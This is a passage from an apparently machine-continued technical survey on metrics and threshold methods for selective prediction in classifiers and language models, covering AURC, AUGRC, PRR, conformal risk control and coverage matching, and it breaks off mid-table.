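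To compare two scores for the same answers, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and record the difference in area. Gogulapati did this with 2,000 draws from 10,000 images, but for AUROC rather than AURC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Combining two confidence signals raised AUROC by 0.0005 over the better-known signal alone, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0015, so the gain could be due to chance. Adding a third signal lowered it by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The same method works for AURC and is slightly simpler there. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had to discard draws in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, because AUROC is undefined for them, but AURC is 0 if every answer is right and 1 if every answer is wrong.

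These intervals account only for the choice of questions. Answers and scores could also change if the same model were run again or a different model were used. Bottman and colleagues tested a new confidence signal that checks whether a model's direct answer matches the one it reaches through simpler sub-questions, and they resampled twelve models instead of questions. Adding the signal raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 0.086 to 0.096 on four sets of questions, and all the intervals were above zero, which is evidence that the gain would extend to similar models.

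### When there is no curve

A model that declines in its own words and gives no confidence score has only one operating point. If it answers 70 of 100 questions, the results don't show which 50 answers it would have kept if it had been more cautious, so there is no area to calculate.

Stating different penalties in the prompt can produce several operating points, but each point comes from a separate run, and the answers may change between runs. These points therefore show how the model responds to instructions rather than how well one set of scores ranks one set of answers.

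To get a full curve, the evaluator has to make the model answer every question and attach a score to each answer. If the model answers and scores only 70 of 100 questions, the curve stops at 70% coverage. Treating those 70 as the whole test would stretch the curve to 100% coverage and hide the abstentions. When the model doesn't state its confidence, the evaluator can ask each question many times and use the share of runs in which the model answers as the score, as Pan and colleagues did to check their Refusal Index.

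## Why summary metrics rank the same systems differently

AURC depends on both accuracy and how well the confidence scores rank the answers, so very different models can have the same AURC. On a large test, a model that is right 95% of the time but has random confidence scores gets an AURC of 0.050, and so does a model that is right only 70% of the time but ranks every error last. Other metrics separate these two factors or combine them differently, so the choice of metric can determine which system ranks first.

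### The alternatives to AURC

In the table, a perfect ranking is one that puts every error after every right answer.

| Metric | Calculation | Better |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score | Higher |
| Excess AURC | AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers | Lower |
| Normalised AURC | Excess AURC ÷ (overall error rate − AURC of a perfect ranking) | Lower |
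| Prediction rejection ratio (PRR) | Share of a perfect ranking's error reduction that the scores achieve | Higher |
| AUGRC | Wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions, averaged over all coverages | Lower |

AUROC measures only how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it is 0.5 for the first model above and 1 for the second. AUGRC measures both this separation and accuracy, but weights them differently from AURC. Lower AUGRC is better, and the first model gets 0.025 while the second gets 0.045, so the second model's perfect separation doesn't make up for its lower accuracy.

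Excess AURC subtracts the area that no ranking could avoid, to try to isolate how well the scores rank the answers. But it still depends on how many answers are wrong. With ten answers and uninformative scores, the expected excess is 0.169 if two answers are wrong and 0.287 if four are. Normalised AURC sets the scale so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and uninformative scores get 1 on average.

PRR compares areas under the error rate of the remaining answers, as the system rejects up to k% of them:

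PRR@k = (area for random rejection − area for the scores) ÷ (area for random rejection − area for a perfect ranking)

If k is 100%, PRR is 1 minus normalised AURC. Some evaluators use a smaller k, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes reports of artefacts when the range extends past 50% rejection. This is probably because so few answers remain that a single error can change the error rate a lot.

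Metric names can also be misleading. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) lists a normalised area for which higher is better, the reverse of the version above. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups AUROC and AURC as measures of how well uncertainty ranks right answers before wrong ones, although AURC also depends on accuracy.

### Three systems with two errors each

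Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and get two wrong. They differ only in where the errors fall when the answers are sorted from most to least confident.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.174 |
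| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Normalised AURC (lower is better) | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| PRR, full range (higher is better) | −0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| PRR@30% (higher is better) | 0.49 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Each system has 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A ranks one error above all eight right answers and the other below them, so 8 of its 16 pairs are in the correct order. B also has 8 pairs in the correct order, because it ranks four right answers above both errors, and C has 7.

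AUROC and AUGRC therefore tie A with B and rank C last, while AURC ranks B first and A far behind. C scores worse than random on AUROC but better than random on normalised AURC.

The difference comes from how much each error counts. In AURC, the error at rank 1 adds 0.293, as the harmonic weights in the previous section imply. In AUGRC, an error at rank r of N adds:

(N − r + 1) ÷ N²

With ten answers, an error adds 0.10 to AUGRC at rank 1, 0.06 at rank 5 and 0.01 at rank 10. SELE, which proved to be a poor approximation of AURC, uses the same linear weights, but AUGRC is a measure in its own right.

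When systems have the same accuracy on the same number of questions, AURC, excess AURC, normalised AURC and full-range PRR rank them in the same order, because each is a rescaled version of the others. AUROC and AUGRC also rank them in the same order as each other. Confidence scores for one set of answers meet this condition, so when evaluators rank those scores differently, it is usually because AURC and AUROC use different weights.

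PRR@30% gives a third order because it covers only the first three rejections. A's first rejection removes an error, while B and C each reject three right answers, which raises their error rate from 20% to 29%. So A is the best of the three if the system will decline only a few questions, but the worst if it will answer very few. The figures in the table assume straight lines between the points.

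### The case for AUGRC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues introduced AUGRC in 2024. They argue that a metric for comparing systems across all thresholds should meet five requirements:

1. It responds to both the accuracy of the answers and the ranking of the confidence scores.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
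3. It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one that comes from outside the model.
5. It works with other measures of error than right or wrong, such as measures that give rare categories equal weight.

AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, and AURC can improve even when accuracy and AUROC both get worse. For example, a fourth system with three errors, at ranks 4, 5 and 6, would be less accurate than system A (70% against 80%) and have a lower AUROC (0.43 against 0.50), but its AURC would be better (0.259 against 0.303). Its AUGRC would be worse (0.18 against 0.11), consistent with the second requirement.

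Other metrics violate this requirement more clearly. Traub and colleagues show that F1-AUC, an earlier measure, falls as accuracy rises above about 56%, even when the ranking is perfect. By their formula, a classifier that makes no errors scores 0.61, while one that is right 56% of the time scores 0.71.

For right-or-wrong grading, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

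This is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that either both answers are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence, but that probability is twice as large. For systems A and B, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. The table has 0.11 because it averages ten separate steps instead of a continuous curve. The difference shrinks as the test gets longer.

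The five requirements are reasonable, but they settle part of the argument in advance. Moving any single error down the ranking lowers AURC, so AURC rewards better rankings in that sense. It violates the second requirement only if "better" is defined by AUROC, as the third requirement explicitly does. Someone who thinks an error at rank 1 is much worse than one at rank 5 would reject the third requirement.

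### Six image datasets and a few bad labels

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and averaged the ranks over 500 resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six datasets. Both sets of rankings were mostly stable in significance tests, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the changes.

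Some of the changes in rank are between scores that perform almost equally well. On BREEDS, a set of everyday objects and animals, one score ranked fourth under AURC but ninth under AUGRC. But the scores ranked fourth to ninth under AUGRC all had values between 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference too small to matter to most users.

The CIFAR-10 results are more worrying for AURC. Traub and colleagues compared a system that learns its confidence score during training with one that measures how uncertain its predictions are over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. The first system had better accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Among the most confident errors of both systems, the researchers found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

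A single mislabelled image ranked first can add almost as much to AURC as all of a model's errors would under a perfect ranking. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an error at rank 1 adds about 0.00098 to AURC, while all 446 errors together would add only about 0.00101 if they were ranked last. The same error at rank 1 adds 0.0001 to AUGRC.

### Evidence from language models

All of these results are for image classifiers, and the evidence for language models is less direct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUGRC for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The researchers trained the models to make agreement between sampled answers a better sign of correctness. Their method had the best average AUGRC for all three models, and the best average area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is 1 minus AURC. But the training changed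 the answers as well as the scores, so the comparison doesn't test whether the two metrics would rank a fixed set of scores differently.

In the study, the method raised AUROC but lowered accuracy, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in AUGRC. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's average AUROC was 0.834, against 0.767 for training on correctness alone. Its accuracy was about two points lower, at 43%, and its AUGRC was almost the same (0.210 against 0.212). A reader who saw only AUROC would expect a much larger benefit than AUGRC shows.

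Comparisons of AUROC with full-range PRR come closer to testing whether AUGRC and AURC rank scores differently, because for a fixed set of answers, AUROC ranks scores as AUGRC does and full-range PRR ranks them as AURC does. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds Spearman correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for the AUROC and PRR rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. It tested Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B on RAGTruth, and Llama 2 models on PreciseWikiQA. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds an almost perfect correlation between AUROC and PRR on longer outputs.

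The choice between AURC and AUGRC therefore probably matters less for the overall order of language-model scores than the image results suggest, but it could still change which score ranks first. With 13 scores, the rank correlation is still 0.945 if the best score drops to fifth and the next four each move up one place. None of these studies reports how often the top three change.

A larger disagreement appears when PRR covers only part of the range. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on writing calls to software functions, where a mistake could delete data or transfer money. It compared the probability of the model's single answer with semantic entropy, calculated from ten further samples. The table gives the averages over 1,000 requests of four kinds.

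| Confidence score | Normalised AURC | PRR@30% | PRR@50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The single-answer probability is clearly better by normalised AURC and slightly better by AUROC. Semantic entropy is better by PRR@30% for all eight combinations of answerable requests. Ye and colleagues explain that PRR@30% depends only on the most uncertain outputs, which a deployed system would withhold. This explanation fits the pattern, as it does for system A above. But the differences in PRR are smaller than the typical standard error for one model (about 0.05), and the eight combinations share the same requests, so they aren't independent confirmations.

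Khallaf and Sharoff saw similar inconsistency with a smaller language model, multilingual BERT, which they trained to separate simple from complex sentences. Their uncertainty methods ranked differently across nine metrics. Some disagreement was likely because three of the nine measure calibration.

### Errors that no threshold removes

The main argument for AURC's extra weight on confident errors is that a threshold cannot remove them without also removing most of the other answers.

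*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses excess AURC rather than AUGRC for this reason. It tests 16 confidence scores from Android malware detectors on 30 months of apps, in the order they appeared. Analysts can review only a limited number of apps each month, and the detector sends them the ones it is least sure about. If it confidently labels a harmful app as safe, no analyst sees that app.

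Herzog and colleagues found this problem in their data, where errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical and therefore received high confidence. One method, CADE, assumes the opposite, that errors occur on apps unlike those in its training data. They also point out that systems with equal AUROC can have different concentrations of confident errors, as with systems A and B.

AUGRC and excess AURC ranked the malware detectors similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, although with 16 scores the top-ranked one could still differ between the two metrics. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, and they report excess AURC alongside a separate measure of detection performance.

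Lei and colleagues prove that expected AURC is lowest when answers are ranked from most to least likely to be right. The same proof works for AUGRC, since its weights also fall from the top rank to the bottom. The two metrics therefore have the same ideal ranking, and the dispute is over whether to score other rankings by averaging selective risk, as AURC does, or the overall wrong rate, as AUGRC does.

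The extra weight is therefore justified when the system will release only its surest answers and its confident errors are real. An evaluator can check the second condition by reading the 20 or so most confident errors. If many come from mistakes in the answer key, AURC mostly measures the quality of the key, and correcting it is better than switching to a metric that hides the problem.

### Errors with unequal costs

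These areas don't reflect how serious each mistake is if the grader records only right and wrong. Suppose a system gives a wrong film date at rank 3 and a wrong drug dose at rank 8. If the two errors trade places, the sequence of right and wrong answers stays the same. Every metric in this section depends only on that sequence, so none of them changes, even though the dangerous error is now much harder to filter out. Lei and colleagues prove this for AURC and excess AURC, and note that it applies to any metric computed from the sequence alone.

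AURC can score the more harmful system as better. Suppose two systems rank the same ten questions identically, and a wrong film date loses 1 point while a wrong dose loses 20. The first system gets the date right and the dose wrong, and the second does the reverse. Their other answers are the same. The first system's AURC is better by 0.109 because its error ranks lower. If points gained and lost are weighted linearly, the second system is better whenever a wrong dose loses more than 5 points.

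Unequal penalties for errors also change the ideal ranking of answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong dose loses 20 points, and a wrong film date loses 1. A dose with a 90% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points, while a film date with a 70% chance has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4. The system should release the date first, although it is less likely to be right.

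AUGRC can include costs if the evaluator replaces each error with its cost before averaging, which Traub and colleagues' fifth requirement allows. The reliability of the result then depends on how accurate those costs are.

### Choosing a metric by purpose

If the operator has already chosen a threshold, coverage and selective risk at that threshold are more useful than any area-under-the-curve metric. Otherwise, the best metric depends on what the evaluator is comparing.

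| Purpose | Metric | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare confidence scores for the same answers | AUROC | A high value doesn't mean that the model is accurate |
| Compare whole systems over all thresholds | AUGRC, with accuracy and AUROC | Differences in accuracy can outweigh differences in ranking |
| Choose a system that will release only its surest answers | AURC | Read the most confident errors first |
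| Choose a system that will decline a small share of questions | PRR up to that share | State the range |
| Compare systems whose errors differ greatly in harm | AUGRC with costs | Publish the costs and try others |

When systems give the same answers, excess AURC and normalised AURC rank them in the same order as AURC. Normalised AURC is easier to compare across datasets, because a value of 1 always means that the confidence scores are no better than random.

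When two metrics disagree, the evaluator should plot both systems' risk-coverage curves and find where they cross. System B has lower selective risk at 10% to 40% coverage, and system A has lower risk at 60% to 90%. An operator who expects the system to answer most questions should therefore choose A, despite its much worse AURC.

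## Setting a threshold to meet a fixed error rate

An operator may know what error rate it can accept before it knows how many questions a system should answer. A hospital, for example, might decide that at most 5% of the answers a system releases may be wrong, and send all other questions to staff. Coverage at a fixed error rate is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping selective risk at or below such a target. In the earlier ten-answer example for the risk-coverage curve, a 20% target allows at most 60% coverage, where one of the six answers is wrong.

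Operators often prefer coverage at a fixed error rate to the area under a curve, because a deployed system runs at one threshold, while the area averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Coverage also shows the remaining workload, since 60% coverage leaves 40% of the questions for staff. And operators don't have to quantify how bad each error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out how hard it would be to quantify this for errors and abstentions by a car's autopilot that can hand control back to the driver.

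The drawback of fixing the error rate is that a comparison can depend on the target chosen. Gogulapati found that one confidence score for an image classifier allowed 84.8% coverage at a 5% target error rate and another allowed 80.6%, but both allowed about 94% at a 10% target.

### Separate questions for choosing and testing

The simplest approach would be to release only answers with at least 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues note that a cut-off of this kind keeps errors below the matching rate if confidence is perfectly calibrated. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so the operator needs graded answers instead:

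1. Split the graded questions at random into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Choose the threshold on the calibration set.
3. Apply that threshold to the test set without changing it, and report coverage and selective risk there.

Reporting the error rate on the same calibration data used to choose the threshold makes the system look better than it is. Suppose every answer has a 6% chance of being wrong, whatever its confidence, so no threshold can meet a 5% target. If a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers, the observed error rate will be 5% or lower about a third of the time. A designer who tries dozens of thresholds will usually find one that seems to meet the target, but its error rate on new questions will be 6%.

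Geifman and El-Yaniv's results show such a gap on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They chose a threshold for a target error rate of 2%. The error rate was 1.19% on the images used to choose the threshold and 1.87% on the test images.

A test set reveals this optimism but doesn't prevent it. If a threshold only just meets the target on the calibration set, its true error rate could easily exceed it. The operator therefore needs a margin below the target, and can use a statistical bound to determine its size.

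### The bound, the search and the correction

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm starts with a threshold that accepts about half of the calibration answers. It calculates an upper bound on the selective risk at that threshold. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so about 1,000 calibration answers require ten steps. The algorithm returns the last threshold and its bound, and the operator still has to check that the bound meets the target.

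If k of the m accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from m. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, the system needs 59 accepted answers without an error to support a claim that its error rate is under 5%. With one error, it needs 93.

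With 35 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, the observed risk is 3.5% and the upper bound is about 4.6%, which meets a 5% target. But the bound is valid only for a single threshold chosen in advance. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true risk, and a search over ten thresholds gives ten chances for this error. The algorithm therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds, so that each bound holds with 99.5% confidence. The bound for 35 errors then rises to about 5.3%, and the threshold fails. To pass, a threshold could have at most 32 errors in 1,000 accepted answers.

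The next table gives the number of accepted answers needed if none of them is wrong.

| Target | One threshold | Ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

If the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same population, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound for at least 95% of possible calibration sets.

The proof in the 2017 paper treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on the results of earlier steps. Gogulapati avoids this problem by fixing 21 candidate thresholds per score on separate data. The published bounds in the 2017 paper are also tighter than those the formula gives. For the 5% target on CIFAR-10, about 218 of 4,805 accepted images were misclassified, and the paper reports a bound of 4.91% with 99.9% confidence. The formula gives about 5.6%, even before the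 correction for several thresholds. The test error rates did stay below the published bounds, but those bounds don't have the stated confidence.

### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Suppose many companies each use their own calibration set to choose a threshold for a target error rate of 5%. A high-probability guarantee limits how many of them end up above 5%. A guarantee that holds only on average allows half of them to have a 7% error rate if the other half have 3%. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year will usually want the high-probability guarantee.

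*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives the second kind. It needs a loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold gets stricter. The overall wrong rate meets this condition, because withholding an answer never adds an error. With n calibration questions and a target α, the method picks the loosest threshold for which:

(wrong accepted answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 questions and a 5% target for wrong answers as a share of all questions, the threshold can allow at most 49 wrong answers. But if the model answers only 10% of the questions, a 5% overall wrong rate means that half of the answers it gives are wrong.

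Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because withholding a correct answer raises the risk. In the ten-answer example, selective risk is 0% at 20% coverage, 33% at 30% and 17% at 60%. With a 20% target, a search that starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure would give 20% coverage instead of 60%. The guarantee can also fail. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, without the condition, the expected loss can exceed the target by almost any amount.

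Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the condition with a measure of stability. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. The target then needs an allowance of:

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (expected K) ÷ (n + 1)

With a target α of 5%, 999 calibration questions and an expected K of 10, β is 1.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos adds β directly to the target, which gives 6.9%. But Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a bound on the expected loss only limits selective risk to α + β ÷ coverage, which is 8.8% at 50% coverage.

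Wang, Ye and colleagues also construct a case in which an earlier method exceeds the error rate it is meant to guarantee. That method chooses the loosest threshold that passes a check on the calibration data, with a small safety margin. With 25 calibration questions and a 20% target, its exact error rate is 20.8%. Their own method starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and loosens it by a limited number of places. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the questions under the new method, with 7.8% wrong. Under the earlier method it answered almost all of them, with 16.0% wrong, still within the target. Two versions of Learn then Test, an older method whose guarantee holds with high probability, also answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. The new guarantee therefore usually means answering fewer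 questions, and it holds only on average over the final calibration set.

Other recent work on language models aims to meet the target error rate with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses an upper confidence bound to pick the loosest threshold that meets the target. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes doubtful claims in long texts more general and allows the risk to exceed the target by a stated margin ε. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) covers classifiers in general and sets two thresholds, one for accepting a case and one for the size of the set of possible answers it returns.

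| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about future questions |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Selective risk below the bound, with high probability | Independent draws from the calibration population |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* | Selective risk within the target, with high probability | Same source as the calibration questions |
| *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* | Risk within the target plus ε, with high probability | Same source as the calibration questions |
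| *Conformal Risk Control* | Expected loss within the target, on average | Exchangeable with the calibration questions |
| Angelopoulos | Selective risk within the target plus an allowance, on average | Exchangeable with the calibration questions |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Selective risk within the target on average, if the starting threshold is safe | Independent draws from the calibration population |

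Questions are exchangeable if shuffling the calibration and future questions would not change their joint probability. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it still rules out a change in the kind of questions users ask.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to a model that ranks candidate molecules for a mass spectrum. The researchers set thresholds on half of the test spectra, with 99.9% confidence, and measured the results on the other half. Without abstention, the correct molecule was missing from the top 20 candidates for 43% of the spectra and was not ranked first for 83%.

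| An answer is right if the molecule is | Target | Achieved risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 | 25% | 22.2% | 51.9% |
| In the top 20 | 10% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Ranked first | 25% | 20.5% | 7.3% |
| Ranked first | 15% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Ranked first | 10% | None | None |

At the 25% target, a laboratory could automatically produce a list of 20 candidates for about half of its spectra. The guarantee may be weaker than it looks, because the bound treats errors as independent. The test set contains 17,556 spectra of only 2,998 molecules, and errors on spectra of the same molecule probably occur together. The candidate lists also always include the correct molecule, which a real database may lack.

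Achieved risk is usually below the target because the bound includes a margin. Gogulapati reports all three separately. For the classifier's best single score, the target was 5%, the bound 4.03% and the test risk 2.05%. The margin was wide because the bounds had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once. Under that requirement, even an error-free rule needs 171 accepted images to be certified. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold could be certified for a score based on how far an image lies from typical examples of its category.

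### Targets that no useful threshold can meet

When no threshold passes, the system has to decline everything, and the evaluator should report that the target was not met rather than a risk of 0%. In the table above, no threshold could meet the 10% target for molecules ranked first. This could reflect a weak model, poor confidence scores or too little calibration data, and more calibration data would help only with the last.

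Very low coverage is hardly better, and it also makes the test result less certain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* shows that the reliability of a measured selective risk depends on the number of accepted answers. At the 15% target, the 1.8% coverage is about 158 spectra, nine of them wrong, so the true risk could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a target error rate unattainable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 10% of the labels wrong and a 10% target, coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Most of the wrong labels marked correct answers as mistakes, which made the system abstain too often.

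### When the questions change after calibration

A threshold can miss its target error rate even if the model and its confidence scores stay the same. Suppose 2% of released answers to easy questions are wrong, and 10% of released answers to hard questions are wrong. If three-quarters of the released answers are to easy questions, selective risk is 4%. If users start asking harder questions and that share falls to half, selective risk rises to 6%.

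Salem and colleagues tested this effect by setting a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raising the share of hard ones to 50%. The table shows how often the error rate on the test questions exceeded the 10% target in 500 random splits of the data.

| Model | Same mix | More hard questions | More hard questions, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
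| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The researchers defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of the splits.

The values in the first column also exceed the 5% that the method is supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but a valid bound already accounts for its size. A more likely cause is that they chose from 100 thresholds without the correction described above. They also counted a failure whenever the error rate on the test sample exceeded 10%, which can happen by chance when the true rate is lower. They call the method conformal risk control, but it uses a high-probability bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

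Changing the prompt can raise the error rate more than changing the mix of questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording made almost no difference. An operator should therefore repeat the calibration after any change to the model or prompt, and regularly grade a random sample of released answers to detect changes in what users ask.

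### An acceptable average with a high error rate in one group

Suppose a system gets 27 of 900 released answers wrong for one group of users and 20 of 100 wrong for another. Its overall selective risk is 4.7%, which meets a 5% target, although the second group's error rate is 20%.

A stricter threshold may not help that group, and even when it does, it can widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the cue is a negation word. When the threshold cut average coverage from 100% to 50%, accuracy on answered questions rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

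On CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold became stricter. The model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident, so the threshold removed its correct answers first. In medicine, a model that treats a chest tube as a sign of fluid around the lungs can miss the fluid in the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who don't have a tube yet.

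Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to reach similar accuracy in every group. Abstention improved those models' accuracy in all groups, but the training needs group labels, which developers don't always have.

Salem and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group, with a correction so that the guarantee covers all groups at once. In their main test, with the same mix of questions in both sets, no group exceeded the 10% target for Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B in any of the 500 splits. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The groups were defined by question difficulty, so the results don't show whether the method would protect groups of people.

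Separate thresholds also need much more data. To certify a 5% target for ten groups at once with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 104 error-free accepted answers from each group, even with only one candidate threshold per group. That is 1,040 answers in total, compared with 59 for a single overall threshold. If a group is too small for this, the operator can report its error rate with a confidence interval or send that group's questions to staff.

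## Comparing models that answer different shares of the questions

Two systems rarely answer the same share of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right.

| | First model | Second model |
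|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Overall wrong rate | 0.05% | 8% |
| Selective risk | 1% | 10% |

The first model has lower error rates and the second has higher accuracy, but none of these figures measures which model is better at choosing which questions to decline. The second model might also get 99% right if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in.

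### The random-withholding baseline

A system can lower its overall wrong rate without making a single good decision. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If a script then withholds 30 of the answers at random, it will on average remove 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The overall wrong rate falls from 40% to 28%, but selective risk is still 40% (28/70). In general, random withholding gives an average of:

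overall wrong rate = coverage × error rate when answering everything

A model with any skill at abstaining must have a selective risk below its own error rate at full coverage.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applied this baseline to language models that decide whether content is harmful. Each model kept the half of the cases it was surest about, and the rest counted as sent to a human reviewer. Every model beat random withholding, by 7.4 points (OLMo 2 7B) to 13.5 points (Mistral 7B). These gains are hard to compare directly, because a model can't gain more than its error rate at full coverage. Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 9.2 points removed about two-thirds of its 13.6% error rate, while Mistral's larger gain removed about half of its 25.5%.

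### Matching coverage

To compare two systems with different coverage, the evaluator can adjust one until it answers as often as the other:

1. Count the questions that the fixed system answers, and call this number k.
2. Have the adjustable system answer every question and give each answer a confidence score.
3. Keep its k most confident answers, choosing at random among answers tied at the cut-off.
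4. Compare the selective risk of the two systems.

When two systems have the same coverage, the one with lower selective risk has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better however heavily errors are penalized. The evaluator can match coverage on the test questions themselves, because setting the cut-off requires only the number of answers, not their grades.

Retraining the fixed system is a poor alternative. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value for abstaining. In eight of nine settings, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 produced models whose coverage differed by less than five percentage points.

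The researchers also excluded any question on which at least one compared method gave a malformed output. Most of these failures came from untrained models, so counting them as errors would have favoured the researchers' own method, which uses a trained model. The exclusion makes sense for studying abstention, but a malformed output is still a failure for the user, so evaluators should report how many questions they dropped.

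### Better answers or better choices

A system can have lower selective risk at matched coverage because it answers better or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two causes by comparing each system's responses with the answers that the starting model gave before any training or filtering. Training may correct some of those answers and break others, and abstention removes some of the wrong ones:

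errors left = initial errors − (answers corrected − answers broken) − initial errors withheld

Dividing by the number of answered questions gives:

selective risk = r₀ ÷ c − G − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the net number of corrected answers as a share of answered questions. D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong, which is abstention precision judged by that model's answers.

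The table applies this to the model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers. Each method withholds 30 answers.

| Method | Withheld answers initially wrong | Net answers corrected | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
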